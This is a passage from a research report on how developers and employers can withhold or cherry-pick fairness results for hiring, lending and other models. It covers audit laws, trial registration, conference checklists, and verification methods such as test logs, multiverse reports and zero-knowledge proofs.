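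Wright and colleagues were careful not to describe the missing audits as widespread lawbreaking. An employer without an audit on its website might not use the kind of software the law covers, might have decided that its software was outside the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden a bad audit, or posted a good one where the students couldn't find it. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could count the employers that had complied but couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

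In Dye's model, a developer can hide a bad score because outsiders don't know whether a score exists. A compulsory audit should remove that doubt, but it returns because employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies.

The study also found signs that some employers had withheld results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but people in the auditing industry, interviewed for a companion study, said that many or even most tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. It did not answer the researchers and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

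The auditors' accounts are the most direct evidence so far that companies have withheld fairness results from the public, but they are second-hand, and the auditors did not say how bad the unpublished results were. The companies may have wanted to avoid lawsuits. Local Law 144 does not prohibit unequal selection rates, but federal law can, and a published ratio of 0.64 could help someone sue.

A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones $500 to $1,500, with each day of use counting as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and noted that a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

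A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), examined 116 audits from 44 reports that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. It found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386, because a complete audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combined groups. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about 42% of complete audits would contain at least one.

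The law led the employers that took part to publish unflattering numbers, including numbers for combined groups. Model cards are voluntary, and only 4 of the 48 detailed ones in an earlier survey covered combined groups.

### How much the published audits reveal

The audits are often less informative than they look. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Employers have to publish the number of applicants whose information is missing, but not the tool's results for them.

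Suppose a tool selects 100 of the 200 applicants known to belong to one group, and the best rate for any group is also 50%, so the group's impact ratio is 1.00. Another 100 applicants did not give their race. If all of them belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's true selection rate would be 33% and its ratio 0.67. Under this assumption, which is extreme, as the researchers said, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that gave enough information to do the calculation. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, 28% could still have been below 0.8.

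Sixteen percent of the reports used test data, some of which had little to do with the tool. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores average about the same for every group, so such an audit would find little bias in any tool.

Combined data caused a different problem. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue's tools, and some of their results were identical. Gerchick and colleagues thought the reports probably drew on the same analyses. The rules can allow this, but a job applicant who reads JetBlue's report can't tell how much of it is about JetBlue.

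Auditors interpreted even the fixed metric differently. An impact ratio should never be above 1, because its denominator is the rate for the most selected group. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Earlier results can also disappear, as when some employers and auditors posted each new audit over the last one at the same web address. The city does not keep a public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues had to save their own copies, and one audit disappeared before they saved it. They recommended that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place.

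### Enforcement in New York City

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

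Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. They also explain that the 32 companies came from lists of companies that had published audits, so the city's review could not have caught a company that disclosed nothing.

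The city is likely to keep relying on complaints to find violations. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of published audits. But it declined to set up another way of looking for violations, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Complaints are a poor way to find a missing audit, because an applicant usually doesn't know what software an employer uses or how much it influences the decision.

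Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by giving up the software, even without enforcement. These employers no longer have fairness results for the software to report selectively. It is unclear whether applicants benefit, because no law requires employers to publish how fairly their human recruiters choose.

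### Documentation for buyers and regulators

Other rules require documentation but mostly keep it from the public. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, to document accuracy for specific groups of people and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. This technical documentation must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector could compare these records with what a developer tells customers.

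The developer still chooses the metrics and groups, and keeps the file for the authorities. Customers get instructions that cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring software. Either way, developers have had little time to show what they will record.

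Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. They can document their models using the Model Documentation Form, which the Commission published in 2025 as part of a voluntary code. The form covers methods for detecting bias in the training data, but not the model's results for each group. Developers give the completed form to regulators on request and parts of it to companies that build on the model, but they don't have to publish it.

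A US rule for health software, published in January 2024, dealt with missing information more directly. Makers of certified medical record systems had to show users a set of "source attributes" for any predictive tool they supplied, such as one that estimates the risk of sepsis. These included the tool developer's approach to fairness and how fair the predictions were in test data. If no information was available about fairness in outside data, the system had to indicate this, so that doctors could distinguish an untested tool from one whose entry was left blank by accident. The rule did not specify which fairness metric to use or which groups to compare. A company that broke the rule risked losing its certification. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing the requirement.

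That same month, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy large language models to ask vendors for model, system or data cards. The guidance carries out an executive order against "woke AI" and addresses ideological bias, so a vendor could satisfy it with a card that has no results for any demographic group. An agency could cancel a vendor's contract if its model was not politically neutral.

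### Whether the results have to be robust

A rule that requires a developer to publish a fairness result can still let it publish one that came out well by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall, whose experiments made the least fair type of model look like the fairest, examined whether four US federal documents from 2022 and 2023 guarded against this. The documents included President Biden's executive order on AI and a voluntary framework from NIST. All four called for fair systems, and some called for repeated testing, but none clearly required evidence that a fairness result would hold on other data.

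The executive order required "robust technical evaluations" mainly for safety. NIST defined robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances and did not connect it with fairness, although it warned that measurements can be "gamed". President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so part of the policy the analysis describes is no longer in force.

Black, Gillis and Hall found a stricter standard in older discrimination law, but it applies to people who sue over unequal results. They usually have to show that the gap is substantial and unlikely to be due to chance. Companies that claim their models are fair have not had to meet a similar test, and the researchers argued that they should.

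Like the four documents, Local Law 144 does not require confidence intervals or results from more than one dataset. It does require a new audit every year, which helps a little if readers can still find the earlier audits, because a lucky result is unlikely to recur every time.

### What a supervisor changes in lending

US lenders have worked under discrimination law for about 50 years, and the regulators who enforce it can inspect a lender's files without waiting for a complaint. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how this works.

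Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a fair lending team and a required procedure for testing models. Interviewees mostly credited fair lending exams for this. One lawyer said that "we go through fair lending exams all the time", and that wanting to avoid an unpleasant one mattered more than the risk of a lawsuit. By contrast, an interviewee who knew the insurance industry had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers would do it only if they had to. Another lawyer said that testing without a legal duty could add to a company's risk, since the results might be used against it.

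Lenders also document more than a model card would. When a lender wants to use a model that produces a disparity, it often prepares a memo for the regulator. One interviewee said the memo lists the model's inputs, its performance, the test results, any less discriminatory alternatives the lender found, and why the lender adopted or rejected them. An inspector can therefore see results that the lender would not advertise.

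Some lenders have rules that may unintentionally limit fairness hacking. Many don't let developers see the results of a model's bias tests, for fear that using data on race to adjust the model could itself be illegal. One lender gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, so that they can't work out applicants' race from repeated results. The limit also stops them from trying 150 versions and keeping the one that happens to score best. But developers may be told to fix a model without learning what is wrong with it.

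The supervisors had not specified a fairness metric, and lenders' practices varied widely. Some lenders compared approval rates, while one checked only whether a model widened existing differences in default rates. Lenders tested mostly for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because "the regulators are fine with what we're doing". For most loans other than mortgages, they had to estimate race from data such as surnames and addresses, which regulators had accepted.

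Lenders had just as much freedom in looking for fairer models. Some built thousands of candidates and accepted a 1% or 2% loss in performance, while others rejected any alternative that performed even slightly worse. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of searching to satisfy the regulator. One lawyer's bank often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. An inspector would find no hidden results from those skipped tests, because none had been produced.

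The interviews are good evidence that supervision leads lenders to test and keep records, but weaker evidence about lenders' honesty. Black, Bogen and colleagues did not inspect any files, and compliance staff have reasons to describe their employers favorably. The sample also left out smaller lenders.

The public learns little from any of this, because inspections are confidential. Confidentiality may encourage lenders to be frank with regulators, but it leaves applicants and researchers no better able to detect a missing result. Detection therefore depends on the regulator, whose policy can change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the main inspectors, announced in a memo that it would no longer carry out bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". It later removed liability for unintentional disparities from its lending regulation. Courts have consistently found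 that the underlying statute still prohibits such disparities when lenders can't justify them, but a court sees a lender's test results only if somebody sues.

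## What trial registration and checklists did in medicine and other sciences

Researchers are supposed to list a clinical trial's planned outcomes in a public registry before the trial begins, so anyone can compare the plan with what the researchers later report. The public cannot check a lender's claims about a model this way, although a bank inspector can compare them with the lender's own files. Medical journals also promote a reporting checklist, which resembles the model card template. Registries and the checklist are both older than model cards, and researchers have measured the effects of each.

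### The CONSORT checklist

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. It first appeared in 1996, and hundreds of journals endorse it. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items. Authors should describe the primary outcome, which is the main test of the treatment, and the secondary outcomes, which are the other effects they planned to measure. They should then give the result for each.

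Some checklist items have no counterpart in the model card template. Under these items, authors name the registry, give the registration date, and tell readers where to find the original plan. They also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, "including any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified". Researchers can change their plans as long as they disclose it. Authors can still answer these items falsely, but readers can check the answers against a dated record.

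### Whether the checklist improved reports

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, trial reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe adequately how researchers kept each patient's treatment assignment secret until the patient enrolled.

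The other significant improvements were in the overall score and in the reporting of the trial's rationale, choice of sample size and method of randomizing. An author could describe all three perfectly and still leave out an outcome with an unfavorable result.

The review also can't establish that endorsement caused the improvement, because none of the evaluations was a randomized experiment and journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors. Endorsement could mean as little as a recommendation in a journal's instructions to authors. Three of the five reviewers also led the CONSORT group, so they were assessing their own work. Hopewell and colleagues still relied on this review in 2025 but conceded that "a causal effect cannot be proven."

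Two later experiments tested whether extra checking helps. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, had journals email some peer reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly. In the 243 trial reports that the journals later published, authors adequately covered 69.3% of the items if their reviewers got the email and 66.6% if they didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance.

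A more thorough check worked better. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 manuscripts that came with a completed CONSORT checklist but, on average, adequately covered fewer than five of eight core items. For half of them, a researcher who knew CONSORT well looked for each item and sent the authors specific requests. Those manuscripts ended up with an average of 7.01 items, compared with 5.68 for the rest. The sample was tiny, and the team had to estimate six of the scores because the journal had rejected those manuscripts.

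Each check took 87 minutes on average. The researcher worked from the manuscript and its checklist, so he could ask for a clearer description of an outcome but could not know about one the authors never mentioned.

### Outcome switching

Outcome switching means dropping a planned outcome, adding a new one, or swapping primary and secondary outcomes, without telling readers. Like fairness hacking, it gives researchers several chances to find a good result by luck.

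Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, looked for switched outcomes in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. For each trial, the team found the last plan from before the trial began, using a protocol (the detailed plan) or, if they could not find one, a registry entry. They then searched the article and its appendices for each planned outcome. When they found undeclared changes, they sent the journal a letter of correction.

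| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes missing | Secondary outcomes missing | New outcomes added without saying so | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 2 of 9 | 34 of 49 | 32 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 3 of 4 | 10 of 36 | 25 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 4 of 22 | 33 of 111 | 53 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 10 of 34 | 76 of 218 | 192 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 0 of 28 | 214 of 404 | 63 | 0 of 20 |
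| Total | 67 | 19 of 97 | 367 of 818 | 365 | 23 of 58 |

The team found these omissions by comparing each article with an earlier record, and could not have found most of them from the article alone. In a trial of a hepatitis C drug, for example, the researchers had planned to report how many patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The article gave a figure for week four, but this was the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. Even the journal's editors confused the two when they defended the article.

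A registry entry could reveal a gap in a model card in the same way. If the developer of the hiring model had registered a plan to report precision for both groups, a reader of the flattering card would know that a planned result was missing.

### How the journals responded

The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Both argued that they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although authors across the five journals had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare an article with its registration and protocol, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

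Editors at *Annals* wrote that specifying outcomes in advance was "not an altar at which to worship", reasonably noting that early plans can be wrong. CONSORT already lets researchers change a plan if they disclose the change, but the researchers in these trials disclosed only 13.7% of the outcomes they had added.

*JAMA* argued more convincingly that authors may not fit every secondary outcome into one article. Some of the 367 missing outcomes may have appeared in later papers. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not speculate about motives, so their count does not show how many outcomes were left out to hide bad results. They do cite an earlier review that covered eight studies of this question, in which switching favored statistically significant results in half the trials. Registries can also be unreliable. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from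 the same period.

Registration therefore helped people detect undeclared changes, at least when someone could spend a few hours checking. It was much less effective at preventing them, since 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared changes even though the law in many countries, including the US, required researchers to register their outcomes. The rate might have been higher without registries. The *New England Journal* was the only one of the five journals with no missing primary outcomes, and its trials were also the most likely to have a public protocol from before the start. With only five journals, this may be a coincidence.

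### Heart trials before and after registration

Better evidence of deterrence would be a change in results once researchers had to commit to an outcome. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

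In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in about half of the 25 trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

Many other things changed around 2000 that could explain this result, and Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some of them. About 60% of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods, so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons. Drug companies were involved in nearly all the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But researchers may have had fewer effective new drugs to test, and patients may already have been getting better care.

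The type of outcome changed too. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Only four of the later trials had a primary outcome of this kind. But the share with a benefit also fell among trials that counted events such as strokes, heart attacks and deaths, from about half to 1 in 21, so the change in outcomes doesn't explain the whole drop.

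The timing also makes it harder to credit registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun before 2000, so their researchers probably registered them partway through. Registering then can still prevent researchers from switching outcomes if nobody has seen the results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before the first patient joins. Some large trials also still find benefits. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) describes 120 very large trials, 33 of which significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome.

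### Registered reports in psychology

Psychologists have tried a stronger version of registration called the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The researchers then have little reason to hide a disappointing result, because it won't affect whether the study is published.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The researchers considered reduced bias a plausible reason for the gap. But psychologists chose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they doubt, such as a disputed finding they want to test again, which would be supported less often in any format.

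Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a plan but the journal does not promise to publish the results, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered and did not find a lower share of positive results among the preregistered ones. If registered reports do reduce selective reporting, the promise to publish may matter more than the plan. No one makes developers a comparable promise, and they can still lose customers over a bad fairness result.

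### Checklists for machine learning papers

Of the two practices, machine learning researchers adopted the checklist first. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, began requiring one in 2019, and language processing conferences followed in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analyzed 10,405 completed checklists from four of these language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to 17 or 18 items, depending on the conference, and could submit a paper regardless of their answers.

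Some checklist items would be useful on a model card. The checklist asked authors whether their paper gave the exact number of training and evaluation runs, and the number of settings they tried before choosing the best. A reader who knows that a developer tried 108 versions will trust the best one less. But fewer than half of authors answered "yes" to the question about settings, and a "yes" meant only that the number was somewhere in the paper.

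Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but the 664 papers that answered "yes" to everything had acceptance rates 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some of these authors had ticked every box to get through the form. They also cite a check from NeurIPS 2019, where authors said their code was available for 38.8% of submissions but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, but the gap is large enough to make other unchecked answers doubtful.

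These findings are several years old, and conferences have since made some checklists public, as Magnusson and colleagues had recommended. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 3,214 checklists that a language conference published with its 2025 papers. In 281 of the 1,809 checklists from the main program (15.5%), the authors gave contradictory answers, such as saying they had used no data or code and then describing its documentation. (The abstract gives 6%, which does not match the paper's own table.) Authors who answered "no" to a question had to explain why, but 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

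A short explanation can be adequate, and a contradiction may be an honest mistake. Jinnath and Zhao also did not test whether the sections that authors cited supported their "yes" answers. Their results are good evidence that authors were careless but weak evidence that they were dishonest. The results also suggest that publishing the answers isn't enough to make authors careful.

Software can do some of the checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an experiment at NeurIPS in which a language model compared authors' checklist answers with their manuscripts. But the model could check only what the authors had written, and as *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out, someone who invented their results can fill in a checklist as easily as anyone else. In a later test, people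 got better verdicts from the NeurIPS assistant by rewriting the checklist explanations without changing the paper.

A stricter check is to run the authors' code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an AI agent that did this for 133 tables and figures in 36 papers. The agent's checks failed for 85 of them, but in 68 of those cases it judged that the authors did not need to act, such as when they had warned that an experiment takes too long to repeat. After human review, the conference organizers contacted authors about 20 problems in ten papers, including missing code and mismatches between code and paper. The authors' fixes and explanations closed all 20, although some results remained unconfirmed.

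Running the code tests only the reported results. If a team tried three test sets and submitted the code for one, the agent would reproduce that result and approve it.

### How testing a model differs from running a trial

Fairness researchers have also proposed preregistration, but registration suits medicine for reasons that often don't apply to models. A trial has a clear start, when the first patient joins, and the results don't exist until months or years later. An ethics board has to approve the plan, so someone outside the team has a copy. A large trial is also too expensive to repeat until it succeeds.

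A developer usually has the finished model and the test data on the same computer, and can run a fairness test in minutes. They could try ten test sets, find one on which the hiring model looks fair, register a plan to use it, and then run the test again. The model card would match the registry, so a team like Goldacre's would find nothing wrong.

Models also change more often than treatments. A developer who retrains a model every month would need to register a new plan each time or explain why the old one still applies, and readers would have to match plans to versions. Medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but developers publish their own cards. The *COMPare* letters suggest that even editors who have this power may not use it.

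The analogy with trial registration is strongest when the test data do not exist yet. An employer could register in January that it will compare precision for groups A and B among everyone who applies that year, using a cut-off of 0.5. No one could run that test early, and if the employer did not report the result the following January, applicants would know which figure to ask for.

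## Methods that could expose unreported results

If an employer registers a test on next year's applicants, outsiders can compare the registered plan with the employer's model card. Researchers have proposed several other methods, including some for models whose test data already exist. A developer who wants a flattering result can choose among groups, metrics, test data and versions of the model. The table shows which of these choices each method could expose if the developer follows the method's rules.

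| Method | Groups | Metrics | Test data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Yes | Yes | Only if the data are new to the developer | Only if the plan names one version |
| Log of every test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiverse report | Options the developer lists | Options the developer lists | Options the developer lists | Options the developer lists |
| More detailed card | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
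| Collection of everyone's results | If someone else published them | If someone else published them | If someone else published them | No |
| Signed or proved result | No | No | Only if someone else picks the data | No |
| Outside test on unseen data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if attempts are limited |

### Preregistration and a log of every test

Meding and Hagendorff suggested preregistering fairness tests as a long-term reform. In the meantime, they wanted developers to decide which groups to compare before analyzing the data, and to label anything added later as exploratory. They also noted that journals often reject papers without solid statistical tests but don't apply this standard to fairness metrics.

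A useful plan for the hiring model would name the version, the groups, the metric (precision), the cut-off of 0.5, the test data and the largest gap the developer would accept. The developer then couldn't find a gap of 30 points and decide afterwards that it was acceptable.

A preregistered plan proves little if the developer has already tested the model privately, so someone else should hold any existing test data until the developer registers it. In *D-Hacking*, Black and colleagues also recommended preregistration but acknowledged that it has important limitations outside experiments.

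If a plan doesn't name a version of the model, the developer can try several. The developer can commit to one version without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the model's file. Any change to the file produces a different hash.

Black and colleagues also suggested requiring companies to record the analyses they ran before choosing a model and dataset for an audit. A complete log would expose all four kinds of choice, and even the number of entries would help. Suppose the hiring model's true rate of finding qualified people is 80% in group A and 70% in group B, and each test set contains 50 qualified people from group A and 20 from group B. By chance, about one test set in five would show no disadvantage for group B. A developer who tried ten separate test sets would get at least one such result about nine times in ten. Readers might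 believe that result if they saw it alone, but the log would also show them the other nine.

Software can log tests automatically at little cost, but developers can run tests on another computer and leave them out of the log. That would mean falsifying a record, which some people might refuse to do even if they would willingly leave a result unreported. A compulsory log could also discourage companies that worry about lawsuits from testing.

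Neither idea is widely used as a public record of fairness tests. The EU's AI Act and the FTC's order against IntelliVision require some records of testing, but companies keep those records for regulators.

### Multiverse reports

Instead of committing to one test, a developer can run every reasonable version of it and publish all the results. Psychologists invented this method, called multiverse analysis, after many of their field's findings proved hard to reproduce. Simson and colleagues adapted it to fairness in these steps:

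1. List the decisions involved in building and testing the model, including those that people usually make out of habit.
2. List the reasonable options for each decision.
3. Combine the options in every possible way.
4. Calculate accuracy and a fairness metric for each combination.
5. Estimate how much each decision, alone or together with others, affects the fairness metric.
6. Look closely at the decisions that matter most.

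The full analysis takes a lot of computing and required training 61,440 models in the study. A smaller version keeps the model fixed and varies only the evaluation, using 28 combinations of groups and test data in the study. This adds little computing time because the developer can reuse the model's predictions, but it would not expose a search through many models. The study also used only one metric, although a developer could repeat the analysis with others.

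A developer can also save money by running only a random sample of the full set. Simson and colleagues tested this by sampling from their 61,440 results and re-estimating the importance of each design decision. With a 1% sample, or about 614 models, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set, but that figure mostly reflects the few decisions that matter a lot. When they compared only the order of importance, which gives minor decisions as much weight as major ones, the correlation was 0.529 with a 1% sample and 0.937 with a 20% sample.

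A small sample of models works well for finding the most important decisions, but it can easily miss extreme results. If ten of the 61,440 models were exceptionally unfair, a 1% sample would include none of them about 90% of the time.

Simson and colleagues recommended publishing the complete results alongside the system. A model card could give the main result, the lowest and highest results, and a link to the rest. The model they examined most closely scored 0.638 on the full test set but a perfect 0 in at least one other evaluation. A card that gave both scores, the evaluation that produced each, and the number of people in each group would show how much the result depended on the evaluation.

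The biggest weakness of a multiverse report is that the developer usually decides which options are reasonable. Suppose five evaluations show a gap of 15 points and five show a gap of 3, so the median is 9. If the developer adds ten evaluations that barely differ from the favorable five, the median falls to 3. Reporting the full range would still reveal the 15-point gap, but the developer could also call the unfavorable five unreasonable and leave them out.

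A regulator or the people affected could draw up the list instead. Simson and colleagues suggested that stakeholders could ask for a multiverse analysis to prevent selective reporting, and warned developers not to use one to find the most flattering evaluation. They published their code but tried the method on only one problem.

### Fairness Cards

A more detailed form can leave a developer less room to be vague. Vladimirova and colleagues proposed a Fairness Card for models that generate text or images, with eight required fields:

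| Field | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| Model and system | The version, and how the product differs from the underlying model |
| Intended use | Users, high-risk uses and uses to avoid |
| Harms | Which harms the tests cover, and from whose perspective |
| Groups | Which characteristics and combinations the developer tested, and how they identified the groups |
| Test protocol | Prompts and their variations, number of responses, random seeds and treatment of refusals |
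| Metrics | Scoring methods, and pass marks that the developer has either preregistered or justified |
| Mitigations | Steps taken to reduce bias, and their side effects |
| Monitoring | How the developer will check later versions |

Recording the random seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices, lets someone else repeat a test. Recording refusals matters because excluding them can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions about each of two religions. It refuses 5 questions about one and 25 about the other, and answers the rest equally well. If the developer discards the refusals, the chatbot appears to treat both religions equally, even though it is five times as likely to refuse a question about the second.

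The card would also reveal some missing groups, because it requires results for combinations of at least the main characteristics. But it has no field for tests the developer ran and discarded, so it would not reveal whether the developer picked the most favorable prompts.

Vladimirova and colleagues also recommended repeating the same tests on each new version and publishing the changes. This could help readers notice when a developer drops a test, as OpenAI did with BBQ in its GPT-5.6 card.

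Completing the card takes work, so the paper proposes a lighter version for academic papers and a broader one for commercial products. Companies that can't release their data would explain what they are withholding and why. The paper's two examples cover its own experiment and a simplified commercial system, so they don't show whether a company would fill in the card candidly.

### Collecting everyone's results in one place

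*Evaluation Cards*, by contrast, asks almost nothing of developers. Reuel and colleagues built a public website that collects existing results from developers, leaderboards and outside testers. It works in four stages:

1. Software gathers the results, descriptions of the benchmarks, and basic facts about the models.
2. It matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".
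3. It files each score under the exact benchmark, subset and metric, so that readers don't confuse an overall score with a score on one part of the test.
4. It shows who reported each score, which details are missing and whether different sources disagree.

Showing results from different parties on one website could reveal some omissions that readers would miss in a single document. For example, if an outside laboratory published a BBQ result for GPT-5.6, the website could show it next to OpenAI's own results. Readers would learn how the model did on BBQ, but not whether OpenAI had run the test. If nobody else had run it, they would learn nothing. For about 98% of the model and benchmark combinations on the site, only one party had reported a result.

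The site marks missing details but gives no grades or penalties. Reuel and colleagues left out steps that don't usually appear in published reports, such as commitments made before a test, pilot runs and changes made partway through. They thought asking for these details would discourage people from using the system, and left these steps to preregistration services. But a developer could use these steps to try several tests and keep the best.

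The website has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it was blank for all 635 benchmarks. The site's sources may not record preregistrations, but the blank fields are no evidence that preregistration is common. Unlike most of the proposals in this section, the site is already running, and its creators are working to integrate it with Hugging Face.

### Signed results from secure hardware

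The formats above leave readers to trust that the published numbers are correct. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, proposed using secure hardware to check them without revealing the model or the test data. Some computer chips can create an enclave, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't interfere with, even if its owner wants to. To add a signed result to a model card,

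1. the developer loads the model and the test data into the enclave,
2. a program in the enclave calculates the result,
3. the enclave signs the result together with hashes of the model and the data, and
4. a reader's software checks the signature, and checks that an approved program produced the result.

The signed results fit Hugging Face's model card format. In tests on small models, signing an accuracy result added at most 0.35% to the running time. For the largest language model tested, the accuracy test took about 109 minutes and the signing 0.14 seconds. The signed and unsigned tests both ran inside an enclave, so these figures exclude any time the enclave itself adds. Duddu and colleagues also described a signed fairness result based on statistical parity but did not time it. It uses the same kind of predictions as the accuracy test, so it should not be much slower.

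### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. It lets a developer convince anyone that a secret model has a certain property without revealing anything else about the model. The obvious way to prove fairness is to prove every prediction on a test set, but this is slow. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimated that one earlier method would take 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a model with 62,000 parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Another earlier method took several minutes for a model with only 130 parameters.

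Zhang and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the gap in statistical parity without using individual predictions, so the calculation took only 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. Their method combines the model's parameters with summary information about the people on whom the model will be used: how far apart the two groups are on average in each input, such as income, and how much people vary within each group. If the groups' inputs are similar and the model can't amplify the difference much, its outputs for the two groups must be similar too.

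The summary information can come from a public source such as the census, so the developer doesn't have to pick a test set. But this approach gives only an upper limit on the gap, and the real gap may be much smaller. *Certified but Private* (2026) notes that the approach produces weaker limits than proofs about how a model treats individual people. It adds that one method for proving individual fairness becomes exponentially slower as a model grows.

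In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) used a newer prototype to prove the size of a model's statistical parity gap on 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They split the records into 32 batches, each of which took less than four seconds to prove. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the gap in the full held-out data.

Uddin and colleagues also wanted to stop banks from picking favorable records. In their design, a random value from a public source would determine the sample, and the proof would confirm that the bank had used that value. They have not built this part, and their experiment used a fixed value that anyone could know in advance.

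They also found that a placeholder code in the mortgage data had distorted the fairness gap, and they published their rule for cleaning the data. How a developer chooses to clean data can also change a result, and a proof doesn't show whether the developer had a good reason for that choice.

Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that enclaves are faster and simpler to use today. But readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found serious flaws in such chips before.

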